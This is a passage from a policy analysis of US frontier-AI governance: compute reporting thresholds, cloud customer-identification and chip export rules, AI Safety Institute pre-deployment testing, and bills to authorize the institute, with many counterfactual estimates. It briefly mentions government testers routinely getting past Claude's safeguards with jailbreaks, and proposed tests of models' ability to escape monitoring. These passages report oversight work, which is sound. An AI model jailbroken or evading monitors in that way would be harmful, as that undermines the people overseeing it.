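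Any fixed threshold has this problem because cheaper computing brings more companies above it, while better algorithms let the most capable developers do more below it. Nesov estimated that new training methods in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in computing power. A model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations without those methods could then be trained with 10^26. The rule applied only above 10^26, so a developer could have trained an equally capable model without having to report it.

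Kaplan proposed measuring models directly instead. Radar Digital described a proposal to test what a finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing new systems, and to place independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Such tests would track danger more closely than the threshold, but they could not replace it in a rule about future plans, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. Commerce could have used a lower operation count as a first screen, then used test results to decide which companies had to answer further questions.

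Finishing the rule would have made such changes slower. BIS had written the thresholds into the regulation, so changing one would have required another proposal, another comment period of at least 30 days and probably another White House review. Judging by the earlier rules, that takes four to ten months, long enough for a new generation of models to appear. But a Harris administration would not have had to wait, because Section 705 allows the government to demand information without issuing a regulation, as BIS did in January 2024. While that power lasted, BIS could have sent the same questions to any developer below the threshold whose models worried officials. It is uncertain whether officials would have noticed the gap in time, since the rule would have given them no information about companies that stayed under both triggers.

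## Commerce rules on cloud customers and exports of chips and model weights

The reporting rule applied to developers in the United States. Developers abroad can train models on rented American computers, which Commerce addressed in a separate, unfinished regulation, the cloud rule of January 2024. A year later, in the last week of Biden's term, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, a much broader rule on exports of AI chips and model weights. The Trump administration refused to enforce that rule and in November 2026 adopted a narrower one on Chinese companies' remote use of chips.

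### What cloud providers would have had to do

The cloud rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covered "infrastructure as a service," meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choice. BIS read the term broadly enough to include proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. Every American company that sold or resold such services would have needed a written customer identification program. The foreign subsidiaries of American providers did not count as providers.

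Under the program, a provider would ask every prospective customer for a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, mainly to find out which customers were foreign. It would then verify the identity of each foreign customer and of any individual who owned at least 25% of that customer or had "substantial control" over it. Providers could design their own checks if these gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify the program to Commerce every year.

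Many foreign companies buy computing capacity from an American provider and resell it. Commerce has little direct authority over these resellers, so the proposal would have required American providers to make each of their foreign resellers run an equivalent identification program. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to correct a problem would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

If many people in a country were using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or a particular foreign person had a pattern of doing so, the commerce secretary could also have banned or set conditions on their accounts for up to a year, with extensions. BIS wrote in its introduction that such an order would take effect after 30 days, but its regulation gave providers at least 180 days to comply. Either would have been slow against hackers who can move to a new server in an afternoon. This power depended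 on evidence of cyberattacks, so a foreign company could not have lost its account merely for training a powerful model. To stop a training run, Commerce would have had to use its separate power to review technology transactions involving foreign adversaries.

The penalties were far heavier than the reporting rule's maximum of $10,000 or a year in prison. A civil penalty could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the maximum for a $140 million training run would be $280 million. Willful violations carried fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

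### One customer's path through the rule

Suppose the final rule is in force in early 2026, and a company in São Paulo wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on an American provider's servers in Virginia. When it applies for an account, it names its founder, who owns 40%, and an investor who owns 30%. The provider checks their passports and the company's registration papers, then opens the account. If the checks had failed, it would have followed its written procedure for refusing, restricting or monitoring such accounts.

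On 2 March, the two companies sign an agreement for the training run. The provider has 15 days, until 17 March, to send BIS a report with these details:

- the customer's identity, owners and means of payment;
- the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip;
- how the weights will be protected, and any serious security breach in the past four years.

BIS can ask for more information, and the provider has another 15 days to answer. If the company had rented through a Brazilian reseller, the reseller would have reported to the American provider by 17 March, and the provider would have passed the report to BIS by 1 April. In either case, training can start on schedule because the provider doesn't need permission.

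A provider could not have avoided the duty by asking no questions, because BIS defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability and treated willful avoidance of the facts as evidence of that awareness. The duty could also arise partway through a training run, if the model turned out to be larger or more capable than planned.

It is less certain that this model would have counted, because BIS had not yet set the technical conditions. Executive Order 14110 set a temporary test, the 10^26 threshold combined with a very large cluster, and BIS planned to publish its own conditions later in "interpretive rules." Agencies can issue these without a comment period, so BIS could have lowered the threshold within weeks, an advantage over the reporting rule. But BIS said the conditions would be binding, and courts do not normally let an interpretive rule create new legal duties, so a provider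 facing a penalty under a new threshold would have had a good defense.

### A legal basis that Trump supplied

The reporting rule depended on the Defense Production Act, while the cloud rule depended on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The 1977 act lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate transactions involving foreign interests and demand records of them. President Barack Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and Biden's last renewal of it before the election came in Visual Compliance's *Notice of March 26, 2024* (2024). On the last full day of his first term, Trump used the same emergency in *Executive Order 13984* (2021) to order Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

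Biden's order added the reports on AI training and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) notified Congress that the order was a further step under the 2015 emergency. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he ended the instruction to collect training reports but left the instruction to identify customers in place.

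Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued himself, appears to still be in force. The orders he revoked on his first day back were Biden's, and in June 2025 he amended the 2015 emergency order rather than ending it. The order's survival to December 2026 is an inference, because the emergency must be renewed every year. The cloud rule has probably remained unfinished, since the administration wrote a new export regulation when it decided to act on rented chips in November 2026. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) had already brought back customer checks in a much narrower form, requiring buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users.

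For Harris, this legal basis would have been more secure than the reporting rule's. A president can renew an emergency alone, whereas Congress had to vote to renew the Defense Production Act in 2025. Republicans would also have found it awkward to attack identity checks that Trump had ordered. The rule would have been vulnerable in court on two grounds. Providers would have had to collect information from American customers to confirm they were American, but the statute is about foreign interests. The statute also exempts "informational materials," which helped TikTok persuade a federal judge to block part of Trump's ban on the app in 2020. Both arguments are weak against requiring reports on foreign companies' training runs.

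### The objections and the missing final rule

Many of the objections date from before the proposal. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) asked for early views on Trump's order and drew 21 comments, which BIS summarized in 2024. Commenters generally supported checking identities but expected the cost to be substantial. Some warned that foreign customers would move to non-American clouds if the secretary could cut them off. Others worried about European and California privacy law, or disagreed about which companies counted as providers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, supported the goal of the 2024 proposal but argued that several deficiencies would make its measures ineffective.

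Some of the 2021 commenters had similarly argued that skilled hackers would get past identity checks. This is a strong objection to checking every small account, since a criminal needs only a stolen identity and a cheap server. It is a much weaker objection to the training reports, because few people could rent $140 million of computing under a false name. The warning about lost customers is also weaker for the training reports, because a developer that needed tens of thousands of advanced chips in 2024 had few alternatives to American providers, while a foreign business that needs ordinary web hosting has plenty.

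BIS's cost estimates ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, for between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper estimate included every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably sell no cloud services. BIS also expected a training report to take 20 minutes on average, which is hard to believe for a document that covers four years of security breaches.

A final rule would have had to set the technical conditions and resolve the conflict between 30 and 180 days. BIS would probably also have defined "substantial control," since it had asked for comments on the term. It had good reason to drop services such as content delivery networks from the rule, because nobody trains frontier models on them. BIS might also have put the training reports into force first and left the wider identity checks for later. The comments support this prediction, but it is more speculative.

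Commerce had not issued a final cloud rule by January 2025, after a long record of delay. Trump's order gave it 180 days to propose a rule, but it took three years. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, Biden's national cybersecurity plan included a commitment to publish a proposal, but the proposal appeared only when the 90-day deadline in Executive Order 14110 arrived. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. The office responsible was also working on the ban on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, which it finished in January 2025. The cloud rule was probably left unfinished because it was a lower priority and because BIS had begun to prefer export controls for dealing with foreign AI.

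A Harris administration could plausibly have issued a final rule in late 2025, though this is speculative. BIS expected to give providers up to a year to comply, so some might not have begun checking customers until late 2026.

### The diffusion rule

BIS published the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025 as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency considers public comments. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors and to give access to American models and large clusters to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, and JD Supra (2025) notes that some security obligations for approved data centers would not start until January 2026.

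The rule sorted the world into three groups.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Few restrictions | Few restrictions on companies based there |
| Most other countries, including Brazil, India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Capped for each country, with exceptions | License required |
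| China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Licenses generally refused | Licenses generally refused |

BIS set the caps in units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000 (1,000 × 16). The basic cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP through 2027:

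790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,000 H100s.

Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per company each year, did not count toward the cap. A company with special approval could install up to about 320,000 H100s. Large American cloud providers could get a global authorization if they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

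The controls on weights applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open models were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best open ones. Like the reporting rule, these controls would not have covered the many frontier models of 2026 that were below the threshold.

The export rules would have applied to the São Paulo company, which would have needed a license to copy its new model's weights from Virginia to Brazil. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud provider could be guilty of aiding an illegal export in such a case, and should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. Export law would therefore have given providers a reason to ask about foreign customers' training runs even if Commerce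 had never finished the cloud rule.

None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

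### Whether Harris would have enforced it

The rule faced strong opposition before Trump took office. Nvidia, which sold most of the chips in question, called it "misguided" on the day BIS published it. The European Commission objected that only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group. Poland, a NATO ally with high military spending, was among those left out. American companies were divided. Anthropic supported the rule and asked for adjustments, while Microsoft asked the new administration to lift the caps on friendly countries.

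If Harris had won, BIS might not have issued the rule in January 2025. It could have consulted allies first and published a proposal in the spring. A Harris administration would then have received the same complaints before committing to a list of countries.

Harris would most plausibly have kept the same system but softened it. Moving Poland and the other excluded EU members to the top group would have changed little in practice, because few of them were likely to need 50,000 advanced chips by 2027. It would also have removed the most embarrassing objection for a president who valued alliances. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia were harder cases, because companies were planning very large data centers there and American officials worried about Chinese access. The rule already allowed a government that signed a security agreement with Washington to double its cap to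 about 100,000 H100s, so Harris could have used the caps to bargain for such agreements.

Nvidia would have wanted much more than this, and it had a reasonable argument that customers who could not get American chips would eventually buy Chinese ones. The argument was stronger for the later years of the caps than for 2025, when Chinese manufacturers could not supply enough advanced chips for their own market. A full replacement of the rule is therefore possible, but less likely than a revision. The inference that Harris would have kept some worldwide limit on chips rests on the rule and on the officials she would probably have retained. The details of any revision are speculative.

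### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Under Trump, export controls on Chinese companies still had a large gap. The companies needed a license to obtain advanced chips, even for their subsidiaries abroad, but they could rent the same chips in another country. The license requirement dates from 2023, and *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that it was still in force. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the gap to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through a cloud is not an export.

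The new rule gets around that opinion by regulating the chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, an exporter needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Taking on such customers later also requires a license. Data centers that already had such customers must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions."

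Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, at one data center or across several linked ones. That is about 750 H100s, which at 40% of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The reporting rule's trigger for clusters was about 130 times higher. The 2026 rule therefore applies to Chinese customers using far less computing power than they would need to train a model of the size Biden's officials had in mind, and it covers running models as well as training them. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

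The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. This brings back part of the diffusion rule's middle group without the caps. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described the plan as a cut-down version of the diffusion rule. BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights, when the new rule came out.

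The table compares the new rule with the cloud rule, assuming that BIS had kept the 10^26 threshold for training reports.

| Case | Cloud rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian-owned data center | Missed, unless the owner resells an American service | License needed |
| A Chinese retailer rents the same chips to recommend products | Missed, with the same exception | Exempt |
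| A Chinese company trains a model above 10^26 on an American provider's servers in Virginia | Customer identified, training reported | Probably missed |
| A Chinese company trains smaller models there | Customer identified, no training report | Probably missed |
| The São Paulo company trains its model there | Customer identified, training reported | Missed |
| A foreign hacker rents one small server there | Customer identified | Missed |

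The Virginia cases are the most surprising, because a Chinese developer that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia may still be able to rent them in the United States. BIS describes its new restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers," and chips that an American company buys and uses at home are not exports. The cloud rule would at least have required the American provider to identify the developer. The 2026 rule is much stronger overseas, because the government can refuse a license, whereas under the cloud rule it would normally have received only a report.

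The two would have worked well together. A Chinese company can stay below the new threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centers, and each owner may know only what it rents out. Officials could have used identity records from American providers and their resellers to spot the same customer in several places, though not at data centers outside the American cloud business.

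Whether Harris would have adopted a remote-access rule earlier is speculative. The idea had support in both parties, and in September 2024 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Any caps she kept would also have limited how many chips Chinese companies could rent in Malaysia. But the history of the 2026 rule is a poor guide to what her officials would have done. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access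 to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

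## Government testing of models before release

Under the two Commerce rules, officials would have learned what companies planned to train and who was renting the computers. The government depended on the AI Safety Institute to find out what a finished model could do, and the institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer let it. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. In return, the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

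*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding. A company could withhold a model from the testers or release it before they had finished. The institute could not order changes or delay a release, whatever it found.

### How a test worked

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) followed much the same procedure for both models they tested together in late 2024. They describe it in their technical report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). During a limited period of access, staff first ran trial versions of their tests on practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the setup that made the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted their prompts and software, ran the full tests, and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

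The simplest tests were questions with known answers. For biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Leading models already matched experts on many tests of textbook knowledge, so a small gain on those tests would have revealed little. LAB-Bench also came with a human score for comparison, based on answers from PhD-level scientists.

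Other tests treated the model as an agent that takes a series of actions. In a typical cybersecurity challenge, it had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of earlier steps. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and included the output in the next message. When the US institute tested OpenAI's o1, each model had ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once, which is reasonable for hacking because an attacker who fails can usually try again.

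### The two published tests

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December. Both models are long out of date, so the results now matter mainly as a record of what government testers could do at the time.

The institutes compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude. The table combines the main scores from two NIST reports, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

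| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

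An apprentice on the British scale has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In the third row, 100% is the largest improvement humans had achieved.

The biggest lead for o1 is in the first row, where it solved 18 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. Each score had a standard error of about eight percentage points, mainly because a different set of challenges could have produced a different result. According to the technical report on o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography, so it had probably improved more at cryptography than at hacking in general.

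Scores from the two reports are hard to compare. The upgraded Claude solved 36% of the British apprentice-level tasks in November but 46% in December, when it was a comparison model for o1. The December set had only 13 tasks at that level, so each task was worth almost eight points. In the American test of improving machine-learning models, Claude averaged 57% in November. NIST lists the same Claude among the December comparison models, none of which averaged more than 49%. Changes in the testers' software might explain these shifts. If an official had set a limit of 50% on the machine-learning test, Claude would have been above it in November and below it in December.

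In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most types of question. With access to specialist software, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The software also improved o1's results. The British institute withheld its own biology findings on both models.

The institutes tested safeguards only in the Claude exercise. Both tried jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and could routinely get past the version of the safeguards they tested. NIST pointed out that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' systems, and that a developer may have further defenses against misuse.

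Both technical reports include a warning not to read the results as a judgment on whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. The testers had little time and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so users with more time and money could probably get more out of the models. Most of the British cybersecurity tasks were at the two easiest skill levels, and none required the skills of a government hacking team. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. A company that wanted to release a model despite an alarming result could therefore have pointed out that the testers had examined a different version.

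### What the National Security Memorandum ordered

Biden's memorandum of 24 October 2024 set deadlines for the institute and for classified tests by other agencies. The dates in the table are calculated from the periods given in the official text (White House, 2024).

| Deadline | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | National Security Agency | Be able to run rapid classified tests of whether models help with cyberattacks |
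| 21 February 2025 | Department of Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two unreleased frontier models; issue guidance to developers; develop or recommend benchmarks |
| 22 April 2025 | Department of Energy | Complete first nuclear evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it |
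| 22 May 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats |
| 21 July 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Report to the president on test findings, fixes and the quality of the methods |
| 21 July 2025 | Department of Energy | Report on nuclear evaluations; set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |

The institute's tests had to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behavior by a model acting on its own, and the use of a model to build other dangerous models. The target of two tests in six months was easy to meet. The Claude test came before the memorandum, but if the o1 test counted, the institute needed only one more by April.

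Biden also made the institute responsible for telling a developer when any agency concluded that its model could significantly harm public safety, and for passing on any recommended fixes. Other agencies had to share their test results with the institute within 30 days. This gave companies one main contact in government instead of separate approaches from several departments. The arrangement did not cover the government's own purchases, since each agency would still evaluate the models it wanted to use.

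Some of this cooperation had already begun. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American cybersecurity tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The classified tests would have gone further. Nuclear weapons information is secret by law, so a company cannot thoroughly check on its own whether its model has worked some of it out.

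A less noticed passage said that the institute's voluntary tests should also address risks to privacy, civil rights and free expression "as appropriate", and the guidance had to cover harassment and impersonation. These are close to the harms Harris had described in London, and neither of the 2024 joint tests covered them. Her appointees would probably have used the passage to add tests for these harms. But the institute had a small staff, so each new subject would have left less time for weapons and cyberattacks.

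### Staff and money

The institute started with very little money. NIST planned to move up to $10 million to it from a research budget that Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million (Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2024). The year's cuts had already led to a hiring freeze at NIST, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). The agency's director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress that the work would become "very, very tough" without more money for the institute.

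Biden asked for a large increase for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) shows that the institute was only one of two parts of the request, although Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) welcomed it as $50 million for the institute. Total funding for this AI work would have risen from $35.0 million to $82.7 million, and positions from 28 to 72. Of the extra $47.7 million, about $5.7 million was for pay and benefits and more than $27 million was for grants and research contracts. The best-paid new technical staff would have earned about $164,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies offered experienced researchers.

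Congress did not provide the increase. According to the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025), House Republicans had wanted to cut NIST by 6%, and Congress extended the reduced 2024 budget through fiscal year 2025. The group added that existing law allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million a year on the institute. Harris would probably have had to accept the same result for 2025, because Republicans would have controlled at least one chamber of the Congress that took office that January. Her first real chance to increase the funding would have been the budget for the year beginning in October 2025.

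The budget documents don't give the institute's headcount, but a rough estimate is possible. The new staff in Biden's request would have cost about $172,000 each per year of work. If the institute spent half of its $10 million on staff at that rate, it could employ about 29 people. Nearly all of its staff were still on probation in early 2025, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, and probationary federal employees are much easier to dismiss. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the Trump administration was about to fire NIST's probationary staff. Harris would have had no reason to fire them, and keeping a trained team might have mattered more in 2025 than a modest budget increase.

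The British institute was much larger. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and several had come from leading AI companies. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put its funding at £100 million ($127 million), around ten times the American institute's. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the British figure covers several years. veda.ng cites a CSIS estimate of about £50 million (roughly $64 million) a year, a little over six times the American budget.

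### How many models the institute could have tested

One way to estimate the institute's capacity is from British costs. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models in a little over a year, at least three of them before launch. If a year's budget paid for all 16, the cost per model was

$64 million ÷ 16 = $4 million.

At that price, $10 million would pay for testing two or three models a year. But the institute contributed to two joint tests in the 98 days between signing its agreements and the release of o1, a rate of about seven a year. The British institute did much of that work, and the US staff could hardly have kept up the pace while also writing the guidance Biden had ordered. Three to seven models a year is therefore a reasonable range for the actual budget, with the higher figure depending on British help.

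If half of the requested $47.7 million had gone to the institute on top of its $10 million, it would have had about $34 million, enough to test eight models at the British cost per model. With all of it, the institute could have tested about 14. These estimates are speculative and may be too low, because the British budget also paid for research, software and international meetings. NIST set a more modest target, which counted benchmarks rather than models. It promised to evaluate three benchmarks in new AI testbeds in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029.

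Eight to 14 tests a year would probably have covered the main releases of the leading American companies, though not every minor version. With three to seven, the institute would have had to choose which models to test. It would have made sense to pick those that seemed likely to bring new abilities, but the institute would have had to judge that before testing them.

### What Harris could have added

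The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in 2024 that it had "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to work on tests, as quoted in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). If so, new agreements with the other companies mostly required paperwork. This inference is firm for Google and Microsoft, which CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists among the companies that had agreed to share models with the British institute before release. TIME's sources said that the British institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release.

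It is less certain that Meta would have agreed to testing before release. Such tests would have been especially valuable for its Llama models, because Meta published their weights and could not recall them once people had downloaded them. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 in October and November 2024, but Meta had already released it, so they did not need the company's permission. NIST described the exercise as practice in joint testing rather than a search for new results. Meta was not hostile to government testing, since it signed an October 2024 letter asking Congress to authorize the American institute.

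It is unclear whether xAI would have signed an agreement. Its owner, Elon Musk, had long warned about the risks of advanced AI, but he had helped fund Trump's campaign. He could have refused for political reasons, or signed to avoid being the only holdout.

The table sorts the main steps by what they required.

| Step | What it needed | Likelihood on the continued course |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with Google and Microsoft | Company consent | Likely (inferred) |
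| Agreements with Meta and xAI | Company consent | Uncertain (speculative) |
| More joint tests with Britain | Consent of the company and the British government | Likely (inferred) |
| More published reports | Staff time, and company consent for confidential details | Likely for cybersecurity, less so for biology (inferred) |
| Classified tests | A presidential order, company consent, and money from other agencies' budgets | Likely, perhaps late (inferred) |
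| Tests of nearly every major release | More money from Congress | Doubtful before 2026 (speculative) |
| Compulsory tests, or power to delay a release | A new law | Unlikely (speculative) |

Working more closely with Britain was the easiest way to get more testing. The two governments had signed a testing agreement in April 2024. Britain had the larger team, while the United States had legal authority over most of the companies and access to its own nuclear secrets. The partnership would probably have shifted its focus toward security even under Harris, since the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

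British practice also suggests what the American institute might have published. In 2026 UK AISI released an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also reported that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. But TIME found that the institute often kept its results private and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them. Companies had little reason to publish this information themselves. In its release document for o1, OpenAI mentioned the government tests but not the results. Readers of American reports under Harris would probably have learned a good deal about what models could do, but much less about what their developers had changed.

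### Whether companies would have stayed

Voluntary testing worked in 2024 partly because it required so little of the companies. They chose how much access to give, and the testers fitted their work into the time available. When the British government asked for model weights in 2023, the companies refused, and officials dropped the request because they thought good relations mattered more. A forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* complained that British testers seemed to have had only shallow access to the original version of that model in June 2024. It warned that users with more time might later find dangerous abilities the testers had missed.

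Better tests would have needed more time with a version close to the final one, which would probably have delayed releases. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 124 days after the original. If it had held the original back for 30 days, the period that Biden gave the Department of Energy for its first nuclear evaluations, the original would have lost about a quarter of its time before the upgrade replaced it. A rival that skipped the test would have gained those weeks. Testing an earlier version avoids the wait, but the testers of o1 had to work around faults in an unfinished model.

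Companies also benefited from the testing. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers found weaknesses in its defenses against misuse, which it then fixed. (The American institute has been called CAISI since 2025.) The classified tests offered expertise that no company could buy. CSIS hoped that a good result might also become a selling point, as crash-test ratings are for cars. That comparison leaves out the car safety agency's legal power to order a recall. An AI company also could not easily advertise a government test that came with a warning not to treat it as a verdict on safety.

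The best evidence on whether companies would have stayed comes from Britain. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had worked with the institute for years and had more reason than most to protect its reputation for safety. Its refusal shows that a long record of cooperation did not guarantee access to the next model. It does not prove that delay was the reason, and an American company might find it harder to refuse its own government, which is also a large customer.

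Under Harris, most companies would probably have continued to submit models to the US AI Safety Institute for testing, as long as the tests took no more than a few weeks and ran alongside their own final checks. They would have been much less willing to postpone a release at the institute's request, unless the testers had found something that alarmed the company too or its competitors had agreed to wait as well. The institute could ask every company for the same delay, but it had no power to enforce it.

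## Bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law

The AI Safety Institute had no basis in statute, but two 2024 bills would have given it one. Senators Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both Californians who led the House AI task force, sponsored the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497).

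### What the two bills would have done

The table compares the main clauses of the Senate and House bills. It uses the Senate text of Cantwell and Young's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* and relies for the House bill on the *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

| Clause | Senate bill | House bill |
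|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline for setting it up | 90 days | None |
| Mission | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Advance the science of measuring AI's reliability, security and safety; develop voluntary practices and standards |
| Testing | Assess systems using public or volunteered information; support red-teaming; offer voluntary tests through a joint program with the Department of Energy | Run evaluations and benchmarks, including by red-teaming |
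| Other tasks | Tools for detecting AI-generated content and protecting training systems from tampering | Help agencies reduce AI risks; assess economic and security risks |
| Special hires | 30, until 2035 | 15, until 2029 |
| Money | No amount given | $10 million authorized for fiscal year 2025 |
| New enforcement powers | None | None |
| Companies' information | Exempt from public-records requests; confidential material stays with the institute | Federal and state governments may not use it to regulate the company that supplied it |
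| Expiry | None for the institute; the testing program ends after seven years | Six years after enactment |

Both bills kept testing voluntary. The Senate bill would have given developers "the opportunity to voluntarily test" their models, and stated that nothing in the testing program required anyone to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information. Neither bill mentioned the 10^26 threshold or let the government delay a release.

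The Senate bill's program with the Department of Energy would still have mattered because it would have given a legal basis, for seven years, to work similar to what Biden's National Security Memorandum had ordered. Officials would have been required to prioritize security weaknesses, including a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own and its usefulness for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They could have used classified facilities at the national laboratories.

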